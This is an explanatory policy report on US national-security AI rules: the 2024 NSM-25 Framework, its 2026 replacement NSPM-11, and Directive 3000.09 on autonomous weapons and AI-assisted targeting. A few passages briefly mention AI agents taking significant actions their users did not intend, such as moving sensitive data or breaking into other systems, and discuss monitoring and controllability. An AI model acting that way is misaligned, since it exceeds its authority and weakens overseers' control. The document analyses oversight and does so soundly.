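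The agency then has to write a risk assessment, which must show that AI suits the task better than the alternatives. The agency probably can't inspect a commercial model's training data, so it must get an adequate description from the supplier. It must also plan for errors, which matter a great deal when real threats are rare. Suppose the model screens one million people, of whom 100 are real threats. If it catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else, or 9,999 people, fewer than one flag in 100 is correct.

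The Framework set no maximum error rate. An agency had to explain how it would measure errors and keep them "reasonably limited". It was not supposed to use the AI unless the benefits meaningfully outweighed the remaining risks, but it could argue, for example, that analysts would quickly dismiss most false positives. When a reporter on the press call raised false positives in commercial AI, an official replied that agencies already had to accredit systems for a given mission, that they would start with pilots, and that the government would keep updating the Framework.

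After the assessment, the agency must test the model under realistic conditions and check, where relevant, whether it makes more mistakes with some groups, such as speakers of a particular dialect. Someone who did not help develop the system should also evaluate it, but only "to the extent practicable". An agency that finds an independent evaluation impracticable can skip it without a waiver, so the omission does not appear in the waiver count.

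The requirement for realistic tests had no such qualifier. But an agency that feared an imminent attack and wanted to start using the model before finishing the tests could get a waiver from its chief AI officer. The officer had to consult the privacy and civil liberties staff or other relevant officials and find in writing that waiting would be an unacceptable impediment to critical operations. The officer then had to tell the agency's leaders immediately, and the department head and national security adviser within three days. None of them had to approve the waiver, and the people whom the untested model flagged would normally never find out.

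### Who was watching?

In this example, the chief AI officer could carry out the independent evaluation, since the White House had named the officer as a possible evaluator. The evaluation then went to a board that the officer usually chaired, and the officer also granted the waivers. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official, had warned in Just Security that it would be a problem if intelligence agencies both ran the waiver process and judged their own work.

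Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House lawyer, proposed that the National Security Council lead a multi-agency review of high-impact operations, with a high bar for skipping it. Deeks thought agencies working in secret should have to justify their decisions to people at some distance from the work, and noted that NSM-25 required no reports to Congress. The Framework included no such review and left each decision to the agency concerned, although the national security adviser received the lists of uses and the notices of waivers.

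The public was entitled to much less. The Pentagon, the Director of National Intelligence and, where appropriate, other departments had to publish the number of waivers each year. Privacy and civil liberties officers had to describe each waiver and its justification in their regular reports, subject to the protection of intelligence sources and methods. Patel thought this reporting could be important but was reserving judgment, because earlier reports had often been "sanitized". Before the memorandum was finished, civil-society groups had complained in a letter to the White House, published by the Brennan Center (2024), that little was known about the AI already in use despite pledges of transparency.

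In December 2024, Buchanan responded to a different criticism, that Biden's safety rules conflicted with the push for speed. He argued that "you can go faster when you go safer". On the press call, officials described internal checks, including a group of lawyers working on new legal questions. Neither response addressed the lack of an outside reviewer.

### Did agencies comply?

It is unclear how far agencies complied before the memorandum ended. When Biden left office, 88 days after signing it, the deadline for appointing officers and boards had passed, but most of the important deadlines had not. The minimum safeguards, the departments' own guidance and the AI Safety Institute's first tests were all due on April 22, 2025, three months into Trump's term. The memorandum was still in force then, so these deadlines still applied.

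The documents that could show whether agencies followed the rules were mostly internal. Agencies sent their lists of high-impact uses to the national security adviser, and several departments had to send the president progress reports by July 21, 2025, then yearly for at least five years. A lack of public evidence therefore does not prove that agencies ignored the rules. The published waiver totals would not have shown whether agencies complied either, because a low number could mean that an agency followed every practice or that it classified few of its uses as high impact.

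Buchanan expected "far more continuity than not" under Trump. Patel had warned that the rules might not survive a new administration. In June 2026 the White House rescinded NSM-25 and its "associated guidance", which would include the Framework.

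## What changed between January 2025 and the June 2026 memorandum?

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. Biden's order had called for NSM-25 and had used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defense, to make AI companies report on their training. Companies that planned to train a model with more than 10^26 operations had to notify the Commerce Department, describe how they would protect the model from theft, and share the results of safety tests. The revocation ended these requirements. Agencies could still ask to test a model under NSM-25, but companies no longer had to tell the government in advance that they planned to train a powerful one.

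### NSM-25 under review

NSM-25 remained in effect, because revoking an order does not cancel a memorandum that a president wrote in response to it. But Trump ordered two reviews that could have ended it. Executive Order 14148, which revoked 14110, gave his national security adviser 45 days to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend which to rescind. Three days later, Executive Order 14179 told the adviser and two other White House officials to review every policy, directive or other action taken under 14110 and identify any that might obstruct American dominance in AI. Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind any of their own agencies' actions that the review identified, where the law allowed. The order, reprinted in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, also called for an AI action plan within 180 days. Trump released the plan in July 2025.

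Because of its origin in Executive Order 14110, NSM-25 was an obvious subject for both reviews. Trump nevertheless announced no decision on it until June 2026. In the meantime agencies had to follow a memorandum that the White House might cancel at any moment, and some of the arrangements it depended on were changing:

- In April 2025, the month when the minimum safeguards came due, OMB rescinded M-24-10. Part of the 2024 Framework's high-impact list was a reference to an appendix of that memorandum, so agencies had to decide whether the old appendix still counted.
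- In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute, which was to lead the unclassified tests of frontier models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.
- The White House had planned to update the Framework through a committee process that Biden set up in 2021. Trump reorganized the National Security Council on his first day in office.

None of these changes released an agency from its duties, but officials deciding how much staff time to spend on risk assessments had good reason to wait. Public documents don't show how many of them waited.

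### The four pillars of NSPM-11

Trump organized his own policy around four "pillars". The White House text assigns these tasks to the national-security agencies:

- Adoption: find missions where AI would help, remove "unnecessary barriers" to rapid deployment, and give staff the most advanced models without delay.
- Adaptation: start with commercial or open-source AI from a variety of suppliers, and customize it or build something in-house when security or the mission rules out a commercial product.
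- Assurance: make sure that AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, that agencies test it, and that no supplier can switch it off.
- Accountability: respect civil liberties and privacy law, with commanders and agency heads responsible at every level.

The assurance pillar is the part of NSPM-11 closest to a technical standard. A system is steerable if people can shape its "internal behavior" so that it pursues the objectives they give it. It is controllable if they can monitor what it does and "take corrective action as needed".

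An intelligence agency that uses a language model to flag people for surveillance could steer the model by fine-tuning it to look for arms smugglers. To control it, staff would also have to see whom it flags and be able to correct it. If the model pursued the right objective but processed messages faster than anyone could check, staff could steer it but would have little control over it.

Vinh Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, interprets these requirements strictly. In his essay for CFR, he wrote that in practice a system must be tested before deployment, monitored while it runs and "severable the moment it goes wrong". The definition of controllability doesn't go that far, because corrective action could mean shutting the system down at once or retraining it next month.

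The definition of reliability is also loose. A reliable system performs "as required, without failure, under given conditions", so whoever writes the requirements decides how good it must be. The surveillance model in the earlier example caught 90 percent of real threats, but fewer than one in 100 of its flags were correct. If the agency required only that the model catch 90 percent of threats, it would count as reliable. The 2024 Framework set no maximum error rate either, but it did require the agency to weigh such errors in a written assessment.

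Trump also defined "AI incident response" as preparing for and recovering from degraded performance or lost data, whether the cause is an attack or a malfunction. The term appears nowhere else in the public text, so the definition imposes no duty by itself. The definition also fits poorly with an AI agent that does something nobody wanted without malfunctioning, such as breaking into another computer system.

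### Surveillance, censorship and bias

In the accountability pillar, Trump barred national-security agencies from developing or using AI to "censor free speech", "embed ideological bias", or carry out "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance".

The surveillance ban adds little to existing law, since it prohibits only what is already unlawful or unauthorized. The agency in the example could still have its model flag people if its lawyers concluded that the surveillance was legal. Nguyen thought the larger question was whether the AI company, the executive branch, the courts or Congress should decide what is lawful. NSPM-11 leaves that decision to the executive branch unless someone manages to bring a case to court.

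The censorship ban could go slightly further than the 2024 Framework, which prohibited agencies from "unlawfully" suppressing speech. Trump left out that word but did not define censorship. If a military unit used AI to find foreign propaganda and asked a website to remove it, its lawyers would have to work out whether the ban applied.

The 2024 list of prohibited uses included nothing like ideological bias, and NSPM-11 does not define the term. An official might now worry that running the Framework's checks for unlawful bias would look ideological, even though a model that misunderstands a dialect will also produce bad intelligence. The policy that is supposed to follow NSPM-11 could resolve this by requiring tests for such errors.

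The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, objected to the memorandum's references to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens". In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), EPIC pointed out that these protections also apply to noncitizens who count as US persons, such as permanent residents. A memorandum can't take those rights away, and Trump ordered agencies to carry it out "consistent with applicable law", but the wording may still affect what agencies check. An agency that tests its flagging model only for mistakes about citizens could overlook errors about millions of permanent residents.

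### What Trump dropped, kept and postponed

| | NSM-25 and the 2024 Framework | NSPM-11 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | Nine, including AI making final immigration decisions | Censorship, ideological bias, and unauthorized or unlawful surveillance | Mostly dropped |
| High-impact list | Seven kinds of activity; departments could add more | None | Dropped; later guidance may restore it |
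| Minimum safeguards | Written assessment, realistic tests, operator training, monitoring and others | General duties to test AI and keep it reliable and controllable | Details left to later guidance |
| Waivers of safeguards | From the chief AI officer, for up to a year at a time | None | Left to later guidance |
| Inventories | Yearly list of high-impact uses for the national security adviser | None, but the later policy must include reporting | Left to later guidance |
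| Testing of frontier models | Voluntary tests for dangerous abilities, led by a civilian institute | Standard methods for testing the AI that agencies use; joint exercises with willing companies | Replaced |
| Computing power | Agencies to consider large-scale AI when building facilities; shared resources for outside researchers | Roadmap for secure AI facilities and a test range | Kept and expanded for security agencies; research access dropped |

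Some of the lost prohibitions only repeated existing law, so removing them changed little. Removing others had real effects, because agencies may no longer face a government-wide ban on using AI to infer someone's religion or politics from biometric data alone, or on estimating civilian casualties with AI that has not been rigorously tested. Other law may prevent some of these uses, and a commander who relied on an untested casualty estimate could violate the law of war. But analysts no longer have a simple list to check. The list also included an item on keeping a human in nuclear decisions, on which Congress still has its own policy.

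The waivers disappeared because no detailed safeguards remained to waive. NSPM-11's only waiver process lets an agency keep a supplier whose contract it would otherwise have to end.

The memoranda also differ on testing. Biden's tests looked for dangerous abilities in a model, even if no agency planned to use it. According to Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), the AI Safety Institute's guidance for companies had to explain how to measure such abilities, test whether safety measures worked, and manage risks throughout a model's development and use. In NSPM-11, Trump asked for methods to verify the systems that agencies adopt. He did not mention biological or chemical weapons, and he did not address the memorandum to the secretary of commerce.

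Trump addressed some frontier-model testing in a separate executive order on June 2, 2026, three days before NSPM-11, and participation is also voluntary under that order. According to heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, the National Security Agency, the federal cybersecurity agency and the Treasury are to develop a secret benchmark that the National Security Agency will use to decide which models count as frontier models. A company can ask whether a model it is still developing is likely to qualify. FEDagent's *President Trump Orders National Security Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption* reports that the order asks companies to submit advanced models "up to 30 days" before releasing them to other trusted partners.

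This could give the government a model earlier than Biden's tests did, since companies often share a model with selected customers before releasing it publicly. But "up to 30 days" sets no minimum, and a company can decline altogether. The order's main concern is also narrower. Trump's White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, calls for a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity and tells agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including frontier models where appropriate.

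Trump went further than Biden on computing power for the security agencies. Biden told them to consider large-scale AI whenever they planned new computing facilities, and to build facilities that could run frontier AI where appropriate. Trump asked for a plan to give every national-security agency enough computing power, with new high-security centers and a range for testing AI. Both treated AI specialists as a national-security need, but Biden emphasized visas for foreign experts, while Trump wanted faster government hiring and a reserve of outside specialists agencies could call on. Biden had also told the National Science Foundation to share computing resources with universities and nonprofits through a pilot program. NSPM-11 has no similar provision, though the foundation could continue the work under other authority.

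### How much of a break was it?

The White House described NSPM-11 as a clean break from NSM-25. In its fact sheet, it called NSM-25 outdated and said it had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and created dangerous dependence on single suppliers. The White House did not identify the provisions responsible for either problem. The charge that the old rules slowed adoption is more plausible, because written assessments and independent reviews take time, but the White House gave no example of a useful system they had delayed.

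EPIC agreed that the change was large but thought it was for the worse. It objected that NSPM-11 has no framework to replace the one from 2024 and gives agencies little information on how to protect the rights it mentions. These objections were accurate when EPIC published them on June 9, although Trump had ordered a new policy for AI in national security systems within 90 days.

Michael Horowitz, who had led the Pentagon's office for policy on emerging capabilities, saw "more continuity than change". He wrote for CFR that experts from both parties had long wanted humans to remain responsible for military AI, and that NSPM-11 is consistent with Biden's memorandum on this. He is right about the two presidents' broad aims, since Biden had also wanted agencies to adopt AI quickly, buy it more easily and keep people accountable. But the two policies differ most in their detailed limits, most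 of which were in the Framework rather than in NSM-25. Small Wars Journal (2026) noted that Trump kept the language on human accountability and civil liberties but discarded the layers of review before deployment.

Horowitz's own reservation was that human accountability works only if the people enforcing it respect checks and balances, and he doubted that others would trust this White House to do so. Under the 2024 rules, a distrustful successor could at least have looked for a missing assessment or an undocumented waiver. Showing that a commander failed to be "accountable" is harder when no published rule lists what the commander had to do.

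Nguyen was more favorable. He described NSPM-11 as an attempt to manage the government's dependence on technology that it did not design and cannot replicate. He thought the government was using contracts and its own tests to make that technology trustworthy, and requiring both speed and safeguards. The memorandum also won some support from people who work on AI policy outside government. In *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, Rocco welcomed the updated military policies and the effort to recruit technical staff. Both views depend heavily on documents that agencies had not yet written.

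### Which documents have appeared?

Trump set deadlines of 90 and 120 days, which fell on September 3 and October 3, 2026. The new version of Directive 3000.09 was among the items due on September 3. The table lists the others and what was publicly known about them in early December.

| Due | Product | Responsible | Public status |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 3 | Policy for AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems and OMB | No publication reported |
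| September 3 | Classified annex | Not named | Secret, so the public can't tell |
| September 3 | Computing roadmap | President's science adviser and OMB | No publication reported |
| October 3 | Standard testing methods | Pentagon, through the National Security Agency, and Director of National Intelligence | Unclear; White House review comes first |
| October 3 | Strategy for AI risk, with basic security practices | Pentagon, National Security Agency and Director of National Intelligence | Unclear; White House review comes first |
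| October 3 | AI training curriculum | Pentagon and Director of National Intelligence | Pentagon still developing basic training |
| October 3 | Faster purchasing, shared data and models, security partnerships with companies, reserve of AI experts | Several agencies | Could be under way without a public document |

The missing policy for national security systems matters most, because it is supposed to supply the detailed rules that Trump removed. The committee could have sent it to the agencies without publishing it. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) requires the committee to keep its guidance on a portal that the owners of these systems can reach on unclassified, secret and top-secret networks.

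Secrecy would be a weak reason to withhold the entire new policy, though. Trump wanted it to be as consistent as appropriate with M-25-21, which is public, and Biden published the 2024 Framework the day he signed NSM-25. An unclassified version should therefore be possible.

The policy may be late. A week after giving the committee this job, Trump re-established it under NSPM-12, with a chair from the National Security Council staff and members from the Pentagon, OMB, the National Security Agency and the office of the Director of National Intelligence. He gave it 30 days to revise its procedures and 90 days to review all its existing policies, along with several other tasks. In the same memorandum, he asked for a report on classified cloud computing and told the people writing it to coordinate with those writing the computing roadmap. So the roadmap was still under way in mid-June, but there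 is no public sign that anyone finished it.

October 3 was the deadline for the agencies to send the testing methods to the White House. Officials will publish the methods "where appropriate" and at suitable levels of classification, so the agencies could have met the deadline without releasing anything. The same is true of the strategy for AI risk, which several White House officials must review before publication.

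There is more evidence about training. Graham (2026) reported in *Pentagon is developing baseline AI training for personnel* on December 7 that the Pentagon was still creating some "very basic" but required AI courses, according to Rebecca Morgan, the director of the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's academy. These courses may not be the curriculum that Trump ordered, which must also cover the intelligence agencies. But if the Pentagon was still working on the basics two months after the deadline, it probably had not trained its whole workforce to use AI under the new rules.

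Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that on September 29 Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence", or "SI", the government's preferred term for AI. Documents that NSPM-11 calls AI policies may therefore appear under another name, which makes them harder to trace.

The NSA (2026) already uses the new term in guidance it released with other agencies on October 20 about incidents during "super intelligence" training and evaluation. The guidance lists ten practices for preparing for and handling cases where AI agents take significant actions their users did not intend, such as moving sensitive data or breaking into other systems. Incidents of this kind fit poorly with the definition in NSPM-11. But the agencies only encourage organizations to follow the guidance, and it is not one of the documents Trump ordered in the memorandum.

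The missing policy also delays updates to the agencies' own rules. Trump told agency heads to update those rules after the new guidance came out, but set no deadline for the first update. It is unclear whether the "associated guidance" he rescinded along with NSM-25 includes policies that individual departments wrote to carry out the Framework. He probably expected at least some of those policies to remain in force, since he told agencies to update them. For now, an intelligence agency that wants to use a model to flag people for surveillance must still obey surveillance law and whatever remains of its own AI policy, but no published government-wide rule requires it to write a risk assessment first.

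## What does Directive 3000.09 require of autonomous weapons?

Directive 3000.09 is a detailed public rule for autonomous weapons. Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it but did not cancel it, and the Department of Defense issued the latest published text in January 2023. It covers the design, testing, purchase and use of weapons, lethal or not, that can do some or all of the work of finding and attacking a target by themselves. It bans no type of weapon. Michael Horowitz, whose office handled the 2023 revision, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

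### Who selects the target?

The directive sorts weapons by who chooses what they attack:

- An autonomous weapon, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon also selects and attacks targets by itself, but an operator can step in and stop it before the damage becomes unacceptable.
- A semi-autonomous weapon is one meant to attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

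The Congressional Research Service points out that a weapon's technical sophistication doesn't determine whether it counts as autonomous. A crude turret that fires at anything warm would count, while an advanced missile that uses AI to steer toward a ship picked by an operator would not.

A semi-autonomous weapon may find and track possible targets, flag them for the operator, control when it fires and guide itself to the target, as long as the operator decides which targets to attack.

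A specific target group is a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, rather than a general class, such as every tank of a certain model. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a case that is hard to classify. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation it spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then search for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are attacking the group the commander selected or choosing targets themselves. The directive has no rule on how long a selection stays valid.

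The definitions also overlap, because the directive defines autonomous weapons by what they can do and semi-autonomous weapons by how the military intends to use them. A drone that can choose its own targets fits both definitions if the military plans to use it only with an operator's approval. In such cases, the review rules depend on the intended use. The article in Just Security cites the defense company Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still makes the final decision on each attack.

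A unit could therefore turn some semi-autonomous weapons into autonomous ones by changing its procedures. The directive requires combatant commanders, who run US military operations, to get senior approval before doing this, unless the new use is exempt from review.

### Human judgment without a human in the loop

The military must design all these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a "human in the loop", a person who approves each target before the weapon attacks, though people often read it that way. It sets out how officials can approve weapons that work without one.

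The Congressional Research Service explains that people can exercise the judgment the directive requires through broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon. For example, a commander might release a weapon over a stretch of sea for one hour and never see the ships it attacks.

In a 2018 paper, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can vary with the weapon and the type of warfare. This flexibility is practical because a person who had to approve every shot would be too slow to stop a salvo of missiles, while an attack in a city calls for much more care. But the directive contains no test for when there is too little human judgment. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition.

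Pentagon officials have described Directive 3000.09 as stricter than it is. In statements to CNN and for NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* (2026), the department said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". That may be true of most current operations, but the directive doesn't require it. Officials could comply with the directive and still approve a weapon that attacks without a person's consent to each target.

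The directive is more concrete about design. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get more input from the operator. Trained operators must have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The technology must be "explainable by relevant personnel". That requirement would be hard to meet with a large language model if officials took it literally, since even the model's developers can't fully explain its outputs. However, the directive requires only "appropriate" technologies of this kind.

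### Testing

The military must test autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. Testers must look for unexpected behavior and check that the weapon can withstand cyberattacks. If the weapon uses AI, they must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram it with new data. After the first operational tests, the military must check that the safety features still work whenever the system changes.

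The directive sets no maximum error rate and no minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, though the under secretary for research and engineering is supposed to oversee the setting of those thresholds. Its aim is to reduce unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", which, according to the glossary, doesn't mean the lowest possible risk. That is sensible up to a point, because sailors can also die when a defensive gun fails to fire.

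Testing depends heavily on the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who sets standards for realistic testing and judges whether the weapons under that office's oversight meet them. Liang reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The testing duties would stay the same, but the office would have far fewer people to check the results.

### Senior review

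Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three top officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. All three must agree each time.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
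| Human judgment | The design allows for it | The system, training and tactics have demonstrated it |
| Failures | The design minimizes them | Protections are in place, and someone monitors for changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can correct it quickly |
| AI | Plans exist to follow the Pentagon's AI ethics principles | Use will be consistent with the principles |
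| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

For a major program, formal development begins at "Milestone B", when the Pentagon moves from maturing the technology to engineering a product. Laboratory work and field experiments before that point need no senior approval. Horowitz confirmed this in 2023, when even the most advanced autonomous programs, such as the Air Force's uncrewed Collaborative Combat Aircraft, were still experimental. A service can therefore work on an autonomous weapon for years before the first review. Any operational use counts as fielding, which requires the second review even if the service calls the weapon a prototype.

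The directive exempts four kinds of weapon from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the military intends them to act autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with personnel, or crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles, against sudden or massed attacks, and that select only "materiel" (equipment) as targets;
- operator-supervised weapons that select equipment as targets in order to defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels on deployment;
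- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jamming a drone's radio.

These weapons still need testing and a legal review. The directive also requires the under secretary for acquisition to ensure that programs document why an exemption applies, but it does not require them to publish the explanation.

Zachary Kallenborn, then a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the third exemption depends heavily on the word "defending". A robot dog carrying supplies through enemy territory could have an automatic cannon to protect itself, and could use it to fight a group of tanks even though no senior official had approved the weapon. Kallenborn added that enemy tanks tend to have people inside, so limiting the weapon to equipment may not protect human life.

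The deputy secretary can waive senior review in cases of "urgent military need" if any one of the four reviewing officials requests it. The directive doesn't define urgency or, unlike the 2024 Framework, limit how long a waiver lasts. Congress has since required the Pentagon to report these waivers to it. A waiver removes only the senior review, so the Pentagon must still test the weapon and follow the law of war.

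### What changed from 2012?

The original 2012 directive already required two senior reviews. The 2023 version made them easier to carry out by adding a flow chart and a working group to advise program managers. It also incorporated the Pentagon's 2020 principles for ethical AI. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Breaking Defense that the old directive had not made clear whom to approach or how to start a review. Mary Wareham of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots thought the new text helped the Pentagon develop autonomous weapons and was "not a policy of self-restraint".

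The revision added an exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles and extended the one for defending bases and crewed platforms to networked defenses, in which the weapon may be far from the place it protects. Breaking Defense noted that such a weapon may keep firing after it loses contact with its remote supervisor. That could save lives if an enemy jams the network before a missile attack, but the weapon could also fire in error and kill people, as Patriot air-defense launchers did in 2003.

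The 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduced at the time, referred to intervention by "a human operator", while the 2023 definition uses only "an operator". The deletion is less alarming than it looks because the new glossary defines an operator as a person, so a commander can't appoint software to supervise a weapon.

### Three systems under the directive

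| | Ship's defensive gun | Loitering munition that picks its own targets | Language model that proposes targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the target? | The gun, under supervision | The munition | A person, from the model's list |
| Category | Operator-supervised autonomous | Autonomous | None, if the model is separate from the weapon |
| Does the directive require tests? | Yes | Yes | No |
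| Does it require senior review? | No | Yes, twice | No |

The Navy's Phalanx gun shoots down missiles that get close to a ship. In automatic mode it selects its own targets, because a sailor could not approve each one in time. This makes it an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09, but it is exempt from senior review as long as a sailor can stop it and it defends a crewed ship against equipment such as missiles. The exemption does not cover targeting people, so it would no longer apply if the Navy wanted the gun to fire on swimmers by itself.

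A loitering munition flies over an area until it finds a target and then crashes into it. Israel's Harpy drone has been able to find and destroy enemy radars by itself since the early 1990s, according to Just Security. Suppose the US Army wanted a similar weapon to hunt for mobile radars in a 20-kilometer square. No exemption would apply, because nobody would select the individual radar and the weapon would be for attack rather than defense.

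Before formal development, the Army would have to show the three officials that the munition would stay inside the square and that its design accounted for risks to other things there, such as a civilian airport's radar. Before fielding the munition, the Army would need test results and trained operators. If the Army later wanted it to target missile launchers too, the new targets would probably differ enough to require both reviews again. But if an operator picked a particular radar truck and the munition only followed it, the weapon would be semi-autonomous and exempt.

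The third system is a language model that reads intercepted messages and drone reports and lists 50 buildings as likely command posts. An officer approves 40, and aircraft bomb them. The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so it doesn't apply to the model. The bombs need no senior review either, because a person selected the targets.

If the Army built a model that suggests targets to an operator into a weapon's own controls, the directive's testing requirements would apply. Senior review still would not be required, because a semi-autonomous weapon is allowed to suggest targets. If the model runs on a separate computer, the directive does not require anyone to measure how often it mistakes an apartment block for a command post.

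Most military uses of frontier models are even further removed from weapons, such as summarizing reports, writing software and helping with planning. The directive covers none of these. It also excludes autonomous cyber capabilities, so an AI agent could choose an enemy power station, break into its controls and shut it down without review under Directive 3000.09, although the law of war would still apply.

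### Targets that software proposes

The directive's most important gap is probably its omission of decision-support systems like this third example, because the military already uses them on a large scale. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes an Army demonstration of the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main software for decision support, in which 20 people did targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003.

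Directive 3000.09 sets no minimum time for a human to review each target. Retired admiral Mark Montgomery told CBS News that during the 2026 war with Iran, the US military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day and striking most of them. He said a human was still in the loop. But a thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds. If ten officers shared the work around the clock, each would have about 14 minutes per target, which might be enough to check a recent photograph but not to trace the sources of all the underlying intelligence.

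NOTUS reports that US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school in Iran early in the war, after labeling it a military facility based on reportedly outdated data. The officer who approves a target has to catch this kind of error. An AI system may not have caused the mistake, since people also rely on old data. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics at a September hearing in Washington warned that AI targeting may outpace people's ability to verify it.

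Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that planners now also ask AI which targets are worth attacking and with what weapons, in addition to how to carry out a given strike. The older process involved many specialists who could catch one another's mistakes, while an AI system's reasoning is very hard to inspect.

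The two main proposals for closing the gap would cover different things. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include the software that commands drones and missiles as well as the weapons themselves, because the important decision increasingly happens in the software that combines sensor data and assigns targets. Their definition would cover a program that sends drones to attack without asking anyone. It would not cover a model whose suggestions an officer approves, because the software must still be able to select and engage targets without further human intervention.

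The House Armed Services Committee's defense bill for fiscal 2027 would cover that model. It would make the Pentagon set guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force, including the development of targets. This wording is broad, because almost any program that an intelligence officer uses might influence such a decision. Three of the Pentagon's most senior officials could not review all of those programs, so mandatory testing and error records, with no senior review, would be more practical.

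The Pentagon has given AI a larger part in the targeting process. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the department approved a new targeting doctrine in April 2026 without publishing it. Under the existing procedures, a person starts each action, but the new doctrine would have AI start some steps under human supervision. A defense official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously. If a person still chooses each target, the doctrine does not create autonomous weapons in the directive's sense, but that person becomes involved later, after software has determined what to look for and what to propose.

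### Has any weapon gone through senior review?

The Pentagon has never publicly confirmed that a particular weapon went through the review process. In March 2019, more than six years after the first directive, a spokesperson said that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review." Breaking Defense suggested that either no program had the characteristics that trigger a review or the deputy secretary had granted waivers.

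Officials became less open about weapon reviews after the 2023 revision. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* reports that a senior Pentagon expert said in August 2023 that "we have started that process", but that the details were classified. A month later, a spokesperson declined to comment on reviews of any particular weapon. In June 2026, DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* described the department as "largely unforthcoming" about the reviews.

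The August 2023 remark suggests that at least one review had begun, but outsiders cannot tell whether it ended in approval. A small number of reviews could be consistent with the rules, since the exemptions cover many of the weapons the Pentagon is known to use. It could also mean that programs describe their weapons as semi-autonomous to avoid review. The documents explaining each exemption would help settle this, but they are internal. Congress has required yearly reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, so some members may know more than the public.

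### The 2026 rewrite

In NSPM-11, Trump ordered an update to the directive by September 3, 2026. The new version must ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. Trump did not say what should happen to senior review, the exemptions or the standard of human judgment. Officials could cite the memorandum's order to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" as a reason to shorten the reviews, or its requirement that AI be reliable and controllable as a reason to keep them.

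By early December, three months after the deadline, the Pentagon had not published a new text, and no news outlet had reported that it had issued one. The new version may have been issued without being released, but it seems somewhat more likely that it is late. The Department of Defense published the 2023 version and announced it in a press release, *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, in which it promised transparency. It must also notify Congress of any change within 30 days, and weapons makers need to know the rules. On the other hand, the unpublished targeting doctrine shows that the current leadership is willing to change important rules quietly. Unless the Pentagon has issued a new version in secret, the 2023 text still applies.

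Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine veteran, questioned the speed of the rewrite a week after Trump ordered it. In a letter to Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked:

- how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including from targets that decision-support systems recommend;
- whether the Pentagon had assessed the risk that adversaries would use incidents with autonomous weapons to cost the United States its access to allied bases and airspace;
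- how it was balancing fast adoption against the risk that enemies would manipulate the weapons;
- what safeguards protected civilians in host countries;
- whether it had briefed allies on autonomous weapons in their territory;
- which staff worked on preventing and responding to civilian harm.

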